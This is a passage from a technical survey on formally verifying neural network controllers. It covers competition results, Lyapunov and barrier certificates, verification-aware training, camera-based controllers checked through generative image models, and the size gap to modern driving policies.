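| TORA with ReLU network, JuliaReach | 1,491 | 184 | 232 | 66 |
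| TORA with sigmoid network, NNV | 4,074 | 411 | 118 | – |
| Unicycle, JuliaReach | 61 | 37 | 16 | 7 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust", JuliaReach | – | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |

Several tasks now take at most a tenth of the time they took in 2023, but not all of this speedup comes from better algorithms. Between 2023 and 2024, JuliaReach's developers switched to much coarser settings for TORA, lowering the degree of the Taylor polynomials in time from 8 to 3. The result is still a proof, but such settings are easier to choose when the developers know the problem in advance. The 2026 gains followed a rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model software, partly because changes to the programming language had slowed the old code. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach was almost three times as fast as in 2025 but less than twice as fast as in 2024.

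The range of solved tasks has not grown in the same way. CORA proved one more navigation task in 2025, but CROWN-Reach had already proved it in 2024. Since 2024, no sound tool has solved a task that was still open then, and docking has been open since at least 2022.

Developers have also had three years to adjust their tools to the same 12 problems. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed adding a comparison on unseen problems, without manual tuning. The two competitions since then have not included one, so the published times, like those from VNN-COMP, show what experts can achieve with their own tools on familiar problems.

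## Certificate functions and training for verifiability

No task in the closed-loop competition lasts longer than 40 seconds. A certificate function assigns a number to every state, which removes the need to follow the system step by step. If that number changes in the required way over a single step from every state in some region, then safety or stability follows for unlimited time. The verifier only has to check that one step, which is an open-loop problem.

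### From many steps to one

A Lyapunov function $V$ shows that a system settles at a target state $x^*$. For a plant that moves in discrete steps, the conditions are

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_k),$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. $V$ behaves like energy that the system loses at every step. With $\kappa = 0.1$, at most 90% of it remains after one step and at most 0.003% after 100 steps.

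A barrier function $b$ shows only that the system never enters a forbidden state:

- $b(x) < 0$ for every starting state
- $b(x) \ge 0$ for every forbidden state
- if $b(x_k) < 0$, then $b(x_{k+1}) < 0$

If $b$ starts negative, it therefore stays negative, and the system can never reach a forbidden state. The braking-distance argument for the cruise controller used such a function. For a car that is closing in, $b = c^2/2B - p$ is negative as long as the gap is larger than the braking distance.

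The one-variable system from the reachability section, whose state halves at every step, shows how a verifier can check such conditions. The next state is $x + N(x)$, where $N$ is the two-ReLU network that computes $-0.5x$. Suppose the state must never reach 1.5, and we try $b(x) = |x| - 1.5$. The verifier can then check the third condition by analyzing the network alone, to determine whether any $x$ between −1.5 and 1.5 puts $x + N(x)$ outside that range.

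Even plain interval bounds are enough to answer this. If the verifier splits the range into four equal pieces, the bounds put the next state between −1.125 and 1.125, so the system is safe forever. Tracking the same system step by step with intervals required 222 pieces to cover only twenty steps.

For a Lyapunov proof, we can try $V(x) = |x|$, which is itself a small ReLU network, $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the verifier has to show that

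$$F(x) = V(x + N(x)) - 0.9\,V(x)$$

is never positive. $F$ is a single network with six ReLUs: two for the controller, two for $V$ at the current state and two for $V$ at the next one. The plant has become an addition inside this network. The true value of $F$ is $-0.4|x|$, so the property holds.

Verification is hardest at the target, where $F$ is exactly 0 and any error in the bounds can make the check fail. Linear bounds are exact if the verifier cuts the region at $x = 0$, because each ReLU is then always on or always off on each side. They fail on any piece with 0 in its interior, however small. A verifier that repeatedly halves the range from −1 to 2 never cuts exactly at 0, so it would never finish.

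### Training a controller together with its certificate

For most systems, nobody knows a suitable $V$ in advance. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train one together with the controller. They build the first two conditions into the formula for $V$, for example by making it a quadratic function whose only zero is the target. They then only have to prove that $V$ decreases from one step to the next.

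The decrease usually cannot hold everywhere, since a weak motor cannot rescue a pendulum from every position and speed. The group therefore chooses a box $\mathcal{B}$ of states around the target and a threshold $\rho$, and asks the verifier to prove for every $x$ in $\mathcal{B}$ that

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ x_{k+1} \in \mathcal{B}\big), \qquad \text{with } x_k = x.$$

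A system that starts at any state in the box with $V(x) < \rho$ then stays within this set of states and converges to the target. The set is a certified part of the "region of attraction".

Earlier methods required $V$ to decrease throughout the box, then kept only the largest level set of $V$ that fit inside it. In a two-variable example from Yang and colleagues, this certifies a circle inside a square, or 79% of the area, although the whole square is safe. For a drone, the search for violations of this condition always found one, so nothing could be certified.

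Training alternates between finding violations and removing them:

1. Pick random states in the box and move each one, by gradient steps, towards a larger violation of the condition.
2. Add the violating states to a growing collection of counterexamples.
3. Adjust the weights of the controller and of $V$ to reduce the violation at every state in the collection.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing more, then run a complete verifier on the whole box.

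Earlier systems called an exact solver in the first step of every round, which was slow. Yang and colleagues run α,β-CROWN only after training. The faster search used during training can miss violations, but this doesn't threaten the guarantee, because the final verification would catch them. If that verification fails, a smaller $\rho$ may still work, so they use bisection to search for the largest one that does. They also changed α,β-CROWN to prioritize cutting the box at the target.

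The training objective needs a term that rewards a large region. Otherwise training could satisfy the condition trivially by making $V$ huge almost everywhere, which would leave only a tiny region. Another term keeps the weights small, which makes the later proof easier.

The hardest of their systems is a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to hold a constant height. Its controller gets six distance readings from a lidar sensor instead of the true state, and a second network, the observer, estimates the state from those readings. The proof has to cover both the true state and the estimation errors, eight variables in all. The controller and the observer each have two layers of eight neurons, yet verification took 8.9 hours.

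Verifying the drone takes so much computation because the condition has to hold over a large eight-dimensional region, with almost no margin near the target, and the formula contains the plant's equations and the sensor model as well as the networks. The controller's size cannot be the cause, since the best tools verify properties of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks in under two minutes.

The guarantee has no time limit, but it holds only if the plant moves in discrete steps and follows its equations exactly, with uncertainty only about where it starts. The proof does not cover a gust of wind or a noisy lidar reading. In continuous time, the rate of change of $V$ replaces the difference in $V$ between two steps. According to Teuber and colleagues, verification of learned barrier functions in continuous time had not got beyond simple linear controllers by 2024.

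A correct verifier can also check the wrong region. Yang and colleagues found this mistake in an earlier system by Wu and colleagues. The program was supposed to leave out a box around the target, where every variable is within 0.1 of zero. Instead, it left out every state in which *any* variable was that close to zero. For an aircraft model with six variables, each ranging from −1 to 1, this removes 47% of the states. After Wu and colleagues corrected the program, training on that model no longer succeeded.

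### Certificates as competition problems

Once the controller, plant and certificate form one network, researchers can run any open-loop tool on the problem. VNN-COMP 2025 included two such benchmarks, which Kaulen and colleagues describe.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark involves verifying a Lyapunov function for a drone with six state variables. The complete network has only 275 parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. To avoid sines and cosines, the benchmark's developers replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A proof therefore applies to the imitation, and extending it to the drone would require a bound on the imitation error. Each problem covers a ring of states, $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 68 rings and found violations in the other 12. No other tool produced results, but α,β-CROWN's own team proposed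 the benchmark.

The other benchmark, cersyve, uses barrier-type safety certificates. Its nine control tasks have two to six state variables, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier must prove that, throughout a bounded state space, every state the certificate labels safe satisfies the safety constraints and that the system never leaves that set of states.

| Tool | Proved | Violations found | Wrong answers |
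|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 0 |

For each task, the benchmark has one certificate from ordinary pre-training and one that its developers also fine-tuned. The even split between proofs and violations suggests that the fine-tuned certificates hold and the pre-trained ones do not, but Kaulen and colleagues do not report results separately for the two types. The tools differ much more in how many properties they prove than in how many violations they find. PyRAT proved every true property of the ACAS Xu networks that year but only a third of the true properties in this benchmark, although its networks have far fewer parameters.

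### A condition derived from a proof

The control-envelope method of Teuber and colleagues, outlined in the first section, starts from a proof about the physics instead of a learned certificate. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, which the ACAS X theorem quoted earlier also uses. In this logic, $[\alpha]\,\phi$ means that $\phi$ holds after every possible run of the program $\alpha$.

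Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a deliberately simple car. Its position is $p$, its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly at least once every $T$ seconds, and $p$ must stay positive. The theorem is

$$T > 0 \wedge p > 0 \rightarrow [(v := *;\ ?(p + Tv > 0);\ t := 0;\ \{p' = v,\, t' = 1 \ \&\ t \le T\})^*]\ p > 0.$$

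In each round, the program picks any velocity $v$ that passes the test $p + Tv > 0$, and the car then moves for at most $T$ seconds. If $p > 0$ at the start of a round, it stays positive throughout, because the car moves in a straight line from $p$ towards $p + Tv$ and both are positive. Since $p > 0$ still holds at the end of the round, the same argument applies to every later round. A statement that each round preserves in this way is called an invariant, and it serves the same purpose as the condition $b(x) < 0$.

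The method then turns to the network:

1. A technique called ModelPlex converts the control part of the program into a formula that compares the state before a decision with the command after it. Here the formula is $p + Tv > 0$.
2. A neural network verifier looks for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's command breaks the formula. For the simple car, it has to prove that $p + T\,N(p) > 0$ whenever $p > 0$.
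3. If no such state exists, everything the network does is something the program was already allowed to do, so the theorem applies to the network too.

The one-variable network applies to this car, with $x$ as the position and $T = 1$. For positive $p$ it gives $N(p) = -0.5p$, so $p + N(p) = 0.5p$, and the condition holds. A network that computed $-3p$ would fail, because $p - 3p$ is negative. Unlike a certificate for a discrete-step plant, the result also covers the moments between decisions, and it still holds if the controller runs at irregular intervals, as long as none exceeds one second.

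Realistic conditions are nonlinear, like the braking rule, and combine many cases with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues built an extension, Mosaic, to handle them. It splits each query into simpler ones with linear constraints, then uses exact reasoning to check whether the counterexamples are real or come from the linear approximation. It also returns every region where the network breaks the condition, so an engineer can retrain the network there or hand those states to a fallback controller.

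The group applied this to the VerticalCAS networks, which the closed-loop competition checks over a horizon of only ten seconds. In some scenarios they proved that the aircraft never collide, with no time limit. In others the networks were unsafe, and the tool listed all the regions with counterexamples, including the reversal from a climb to a descent mentioned earlier. Closed-loop tools could not prove safety for unlimited time because their approximation errors were too large.

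Prebet and colleagues moved on to highway driving, with two cars in a single lane. Unlike in the earlier cruise-control proof, the car ahead can accelerate and brake at any time, and the follower may not always have full braking power, which greatly changes the gap it needs. For example, if both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop in 56 metres. A follower that can count on only 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, so it needs a gap of at least 34 metres even if it reacts instantly.

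The group checked two networks trained in the case study's simulator and characterised all their unsafe behaviour. They first noticed that the simulator did not match the written specification. They tried to correct this but still found many counterexamples, which they take as a sign of problems in the training environment. Ordinary testing in that simulator could easily have missed such faults, since the tests would share its mistakes.

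With this approach, the network verifier does not need to analyze the plant's motion, because the proof in logic already covers it. But someone has to provide a control envelope and an invariant, so a plant without a known envelope needs a new proof.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Rewriting a network can make a property harder to prove, as the Relusplitter benchmark showed, and training can make it easier.

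*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness in training on counterexamples. Once the search finds no more violating states, training has nothing left to correct, but the verifier's bounds over whole boxes of states may still be so loose that it has to split the boxes billions of times. The paper's method, CT-BaB, therefore trains on the bounds themselves. For each box, it computes an upper bound on the violation and adjusts the weights to push that bound to zero or below. This is possible because linear bound propagation is differentiable.

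A single bound for the entire region would be useless, so CT-BaB starts with a grid of boxes and keeps halving those it cannot yet verify. For the drone with the lidar sensor, it started with 44,032 boxes and ended with 20.4 million, of which it could verify 94% without further splitting. α,β-CROWN then starts from these boxes and finishes the proof. The guarantee depends entirely on this last step, so nobody has to trust the training.

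The table compares the two kinds of training on the same systems. The last column gives the certified region as a share of the box that CT-BaB searched.

| System | Variables | Controller layers | Verification, trained on counterexamples | Verification, trained on bounds | Growth of certified region | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1× | 88% |
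| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1× | 58% |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2.0× | 52% |
| Drone | 6 | 8, 8 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16× | 1.0% |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | 8, 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164× | 0.1% |

The verifier needed the boxes from training to get these times. Without them, it had not finished verifying the drone with lidar after 12 hours. Even with them, it went through 2.7 billion pieces.

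The shares in the last column make the regions seem smaller than they are, because volume shrinks quickly with width in many dimensions. A region with 0.1% of the volume of an eight-dimensional box is comparable to a box about 43% as wide in every direction. By the same measure, the 164-fold growth makes the region nearly twice as wide. Still, the trend is clear, and both groups name the number of state variables as the main obstacle. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the network's internal neurons as well as its inputs during training, but have not tried it.

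Verification-aware training also helps when a tool tracks the system step by step. The navigation task in the closed-loop competition is designed to measure this effect. A robot starts at rest in a square 0.2 units wide around the point (3, 3). Six seconds later it must be within 0.5 units of the origin in each coordinate, without having touched a square obstacle directly between the starting square and the origin. The task has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights based on individual states. The other was trained on small sets of possible states, with updates that took each whole set into account.

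Sasaki and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Tool | Ordinary controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 412 s | proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved in 135 s, 640 pieces | proved in 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not proved | proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result | proved in 33 s, 225 pieces |

For CORA the difference is a factor of about 180, more than any tool gained on a task between 2023 and 2026. CORA's developers also work on set-based training, and their version pushes zonotopes through the network much as CORA does. This may be why CORA benefits more than CROWN-Reach. But the set-trained controller was also easier for CROWN-Reach to verify, and it was the only one JuliaReach could verify, so the training helps more than one tool. It probably makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the state, so each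 control period adds less error to the computed sets, which matters over 30 periods.

It is still unclear how much performance controllers lose in exchange for an easier proof. Sasaki and colleagues report that both of their controllers reach the goal and avoid the obstacle, but publish no path lengths, control effort or training rewards. Shi and colleagues compare mainly verification times and certified regions. Their regions grew, so there is no sign that the controllers work from fewer states, but a larger region does not show that a controller reaches its target as quickly or as smoothly. They do report that training often took longer than for Yang and colleagues, reaching two hours for the drone with lidar. On that system, the faster verification saved more time than the extra training took.

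Training that discourages sharp reactions seems likely to cause some loss of performance on tasks that require abrupt decisions. A car following another, for example, may have to change from coasting to full braking within a few metres, which such training makes harder. The navigation task doesn't test for this loss because the robot can steer around a fixed obstacle gradually.

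## Controllers that take camera images as input

Every controller so far has received a few exact numbers, such as a gap and a speed. A camera-based controller receives hundreds or thousands of pixel values instead, and a closed-loop proof has to establish which values are possible in each state. One step of the loop is

$$x_{k+1} = D(x_k,\; N(P(x_k, e_k))),$$

where $x_k$ is the state, $P$ the camera, $N$ the network and $D$ the motion of the plant over one control period. The term $e_k$ stands for everything else that affects the picture. Engineers have equations for $D$, and the weights define $N$, but nobody has an equation for $P$.

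*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a network that should recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. The pixels depend on the distance, the look of the car, the weather and the other objects on the road, and no formula describes the set of all such images. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a model they can define mathematically. The proof applies to the real vehicle only if the model covers the images the real camera produces.

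### What robustness to pixel changes leaves out

The most common property verified for image networks is local robustness, which means that small changes to an image's pixels do not change the network's output much. Verifying it requires no model of the camera, but it only compares the network's output on the changed image with its output on the original. A lane-keeping network that mistakes a position half a metre left of centre for the centre can therefore be robust and still steer wrongly.

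The permitted changes are also tiny. In one of the VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe, each pixel may change by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A shadow across the road changes many pixels far more, and moving the camera a few centimetres sideways changes some pixels from white paint to dark asphalt. Robustness is also an open-loop property, so proving it does not show where the car will be several hundred images later.

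Another benchmark, MetaRoom, uses camera movements instead of noise, but these are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels that far in two microseconds. The benchmark gives the verifier only each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, so the verifier must also allow for combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

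The competition also includes a reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2, which takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. The network proposes five boxes for each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, 845 in all. It passes if at least one box still identifies the right object with enough confidence under noise, even if other boxes report objects that are not there.

### A generated camera for a taxiing aircraft

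Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generative network to take the camera's place. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, the first author of the Reluplex paper.) Their controller uses images from a camera on the wing to keep a Cessna on a runway as it moves at 5 metres per second. The state consists of the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line and its heading error $\theta$. The controller's network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle, $-0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$.

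1. The group collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and reduced each to the 8 by 16 grey pixels that the controller expects.
2. They trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One part, the generator, produces images, and another learns to tell them from the training images, which pushes the generator to improve. This generator receives $p$, $\theta$ and two "latent" numbers, which account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
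3. They trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original.
4. They connected the simpler generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs, whereas the controller alone has 128.

The rest of the analysis uses the cell method that Julian and Kochenderfer applied to collision avoidance, with 16,384 cells. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there indefinitely. The analysis did not determine what happens from some starting states, mainly those near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn back.

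Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with more precise methods and reduced the final number of reachable cells from 661 to 383 in 51 hours of computing. They reduced it to 240 by analysing two control periods as one large network, which took 3,955 hours.

These proofs assume that the generator can produce every image the camera might take. Sydney Katz and colleagues tested this by searching for the generated image closest to each training image. The test is useful, but it compares the generator only with simulated images of the same 200 metres. A poor generator can also make a proof easier, because the proof has fewer images to cover. One of the group's simplified generators produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. The group rejected it, but a proof using it would have looked just as strong.

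### Emergency braking from images

Cai and colleagues applied the method to a car that has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance to the vehicle and the car's speed. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the generator takes the distance and four latent numbers as input. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett later studied the same problem in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). Both groups divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells.

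| Analysis | Images | Decisions per second | Crash found | Proved safe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | grey | 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 | – |
| Cai and colleagues | grey | 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 | 374 |
| Cai and colleagues | grey | 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 | – |
| Cai and colleagues | colour | 10 | 3,517 | 5,707 | 776 | 3,609 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | grey | 20 | 3,464 | 6,536 | 0 | 1,043 |
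| Akinwande and colleagues | colour | 20 | 3,498 | 4,677 | 1,825 | 550 |

The network could not have prevented most of the crashes. Even a car that braked from the start at the model's maximum, about 7.9 metres per second squared, would crash from roughly 32% of the starting states.

In the first three rows of the table, the controller gets slightly worse as it decides less often, but it becomes much easier to verify because the analysis rounds the car's position fewer times. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, but the analysis stores its position in cells 60 centimetres wide. Each rounding can therefore make the car appear to have advanced a whole cell, until it appears to hit the obstacle. When Cai and colleagues rounded after every control period, they could not prove any cell safe at 20 decisions per second. The results in the table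 come from rounding after every third period.

Akinwande and colleagues settled the remaining grey cells mainly by combining forward and backward analysis, as in the FABRIC strategy. They spent about 1,030 of the 1,043 hours on cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided.

The grey result covers less variety than it seems to. The generator was trained on four latent numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but both proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01. About four in a billion random draws have all four numbers in that range, so the proofs probably cover little more than one image for each distance. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes this variation entirely by using a model that produces exactly one image per state.

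For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a small image generator, which they call a world model. Its only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so the range in the proof is easy to interpret. They trained the generator on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. On images left out of training, it scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for the earlier colour GAN. The proof allows the sun's height to jump between one image and the next. The proof does not cover rain or other kinds of obstacle, and no theorem connects the generated images to those from a real camera.

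The group had not yet examined 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells in the colour analysis, and estimates that the full job would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The analysis also used a perception network that is easier to verify than the original benchmark's, which relies on attention, the mechanism behind transformers. In a separate test with 10 GPU-hours for each network, the group proved 120 cells safe with the easier network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, though, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the easier network.

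VNN-COMP 2025 has tasks with similar generators, which turn a distance and four latent numbers into images of 32 or 64 pixels a side. The networks have up to 68 million parameters. Verifying networks this large is feasible partly because they have only five inputs, each of which varies over a small range. The tasks are open-loop. The verifier has to prove that the distance read from the generated image is close to the distance given to the generator. The network that reads the image was trained alongside the generator to judge its pictures, so the proof does not concern a controller.

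### Replacing perception with its errors

A proof can also leave out the images and keep only the error in what the network reads from them. Take the braking rule from the first section. If a camera estimates the gap with an error of at most $\epsilon$ metres, the controller can add $\epsilon$ to the threshold and brake whenever the estimate is at most

$$\frac{c^2}{2B} + cT + \epsilon,$$

and the original safety proof still applies. At 15 metres per second, an error of up to 2 metres moves the braking point from 20.25 to 22.25 metres. The difficulty is now to show that the error never exceeds $\epsilon$. An average error, like the 0.17 metres above, does not show this.

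Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, calculated how much error a lane-keeping car can tolerate. The car uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in 512 by 256 pixel images, to estimate the car's distance from the lane's centre and its angle to the lane. They first chose a condition that, if preserved at every step, keeps the car in its lane. For each region of states, they fitted a formula for LaneNet's typical estimate, including its bias. They then computed the largest circle around that estimate in which every value leads to steering that preserves the condition. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, can confirm the result for the controller's code.

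This proves that the car stays in its lane on a straight road, provided every estimate falls inside its circle. The group measured how often LaneNet meets this condition in simulation, but did not try to prove that it always does. More than 90% of the estimates fell inside in some conditions, but the match was poor in parts of the state space. An estimate outside the circle may still be harmless, but the proof does not cover it. If 90% of estimates fell inside and errors were independent, only about one in 200 runs of 50 images would have every estimate inside.

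*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a network's measured error rates to calculate the probability that an aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. Boeing developed the network, TaxiNet, for an experimental taxiing system. The researchers tested it on 11,108 images with known positions, dividing the aircraft's heading into three classes and its position into five. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 4,748 correctly (67.5%), 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. These shares become the probabilities in a small model of the aircraft, which a tool called PRISM uses to compute this probability. For 30 steps, the computation takes less than a tenth of a second because the model's size does not depend on the network's size.

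The accuracy of the probability depends on the counts used to calculate it. TaxiNet answered "right" for none of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. The group also computed confidence intervals for the final result, but completed only four steps within two hours and left out transitions that never occurred in the data.

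A more serious assumption is that errors in successive images are independent. Suppose a network is wrong in 1% of bright images and 50% of dark ones, half of all trips take place in the dark, and three errors in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. Pooling the images gives an error rate of 25.5%, so if errors were independent, the chance that three given images are all wrong would be about 1.7%. But the lighting stays the same throughout a trip, so the chance is actually 12.5% on dark trips and more than 6% overall. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by building separate models of TaxiNet for bright and dark conditions.

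The same assumption affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested. A check on the network's internal values rejects about 18% of images. After each rejection the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If failures were independent, ten in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. But a second picture of the same taxiway in the same light seems likely to be rejected for the same reason. The group states that its analysis requires representative images and conditions that do not change over time. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks such guarantees against data from the setting where the system will operate.

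### A lidar-guided car in a real hallway

For some sensors, geometry does supply the missing equation. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified a model racing car that steers through a hallway using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. If a wall is at distance $d$ and a ray meets it at an angle $\gamma$ from the perpendicular, the reading is

$$y = \frac{d}{\cos\gamma}.$$

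The car drives for seven seconds, at up to about 2.4 metres per second, and makes a right-angle turn. It starts somewhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide and must never come within 30 centimetres of a wall.

Even with this simple sensor, the proof takes a lot of computation. With a wall one metre away, a ray at 75 degrees reads 3.86 metres and a ray at 76 degrees reads 4.13, so a small uncertainty in the car's heading becomes a large one in the readings. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to check both cases. The group used Verisig and had to divide the starting strip into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide. For networks with 21 rays, each piece took between one and two and a half hours on average, and only about a tenth of that time was spent on the network. With 41 rays, two of the 100 pieces did not finish within a day. The group got no proof with 61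 rays, and the real lidar has 1,081.

Ivanov and colleagues then ran the 12 controllers with 21 rays on the real car, ten times each, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Shiny surfaces can deflect a laser beam, which makes the wall seem absent, so the group ran the test both with most of these surfaces covered and with the hallway unchanged. Verisig had verified seven of the 12 controllers. Adding up the published results gives these totals:

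| Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, the unverified controllers did as well as the verified ones, so the totals do not support the group's conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. In the unchanged hallway, one verified controller completed none of its ten runs and another completed only two. The training method predicted success there much better than verification did. The six controllers trained with an algorithm called TD3 completed 54 of 60 runs, and the six trained with an older one, DDPG, completed 22.

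The proofs were correct under the assumption that every ray returns the distance to a wall. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the corner in simulation, they saw crashes much like those in the hallway. They then tried and failed to train a controller that could cope with missing rays.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) also uses geometry to model how the system's state determines the camera image. Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models accurate but unsuitable for complex scenes. An engineer can measure the few flat walls of a hallway, but would have to describe each pedestrian, parked car and tree on a street separately.

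## The distance in size and difficulty to driving policies

A network that drives a car through city traffic is far larger than any controller described so far. NVIDIA, the chip maker, publishes the weights of a family of driving policies called Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists 8.2 billion parameters for the part that processes images and text, and 2.3 billion for an "action expert" that plans the car's path. Together that is about 800,000 times as many as in an ACAS Xu network. The policy makes each decision as follows:

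1. Four cameras supply four images each, taken over 0.4 seconds. After downsampling, the 16 images contain about 8.8 million colour values. The network converts patches of the images into tokens, lists of numbers that it processes in sequence, as a language model processes words. Other tokens represent the car's recent motion and any instructions in text.
2. The network writes a short text, one token at a time, that names a driving decision and the reasons for it.
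3. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it into 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second.
4. Simple equations of motion turn these pairs into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

An earlier version took 99 milliseconds to do all this in road tests, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The newer Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and takes images from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA suggests using it as a teacher for smaller networks that run in the car.

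Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, combines two networks: a fast encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model for complex situations (*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving*, 2025). For planning alone, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 research models at Waymo with 0.9 to 118 million parameters (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). These models take in a list of road users with positions, headings and speeds, plus a map and the state of the traffic lights, rather than pixels. The models in Waymo's cars may be different.

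EVMagz reports that GAIA-3, a model from the British developer Wayve, has 15 billion parameters, but it generates scenes for testing and does not drive.

| Network | Size | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one of 45 | 300 neurons, 13,000 parameters | 5 numbers | 5 scores |
| Closed-loop competition 2026, largest values | 1,000 neurons, 5 hidden layers | 12 numbers | 6 commands |
| Waymo's research planners | 0.9 to 118 million parameters | 673 tokens for road users, map and lights | path for 11 seconds |
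| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | 150,528 colour values | 1,000 scores |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10.5 billion parameters | 8.8 million colour values, motion, text | text and 64 pairs of numbers |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion parameters | up to 7 cameras, motion, text | text and path |

The values for the closed-loop competition come from Sasaki and colleagues and belong to different networks.

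### Why the parameter count misleads

VGG16 is in the table because it is a benchmark in VNN-COMP, the open-loop competition that Kaulen and colleagues report on. It has 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but a query can involve changing only one pixel. Each neuron in VGG16's first layer receives a patch of three by three pixels, so one pixel affects only 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The verifier can treat the others as constants. The change spreads in later layers, but if it is small, few ReLUs can switch between on and off.

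Parameter count is also a poor guide to the number of ReLUs. About 103 million of VGG16's parameters belong to a single layer with 4,096 ReLUs. The convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in the image, so they have 13.5 million ReLUs but only 15 million parameters.

Small networks can also be hard to verify if the input region is wide, as it was for the drone with a lidar sensor. Verifying a driving policy would involve both a huge network and a wide region, and neither the VGG16 case nor the drone case had both.

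### What multiplies the number of cases

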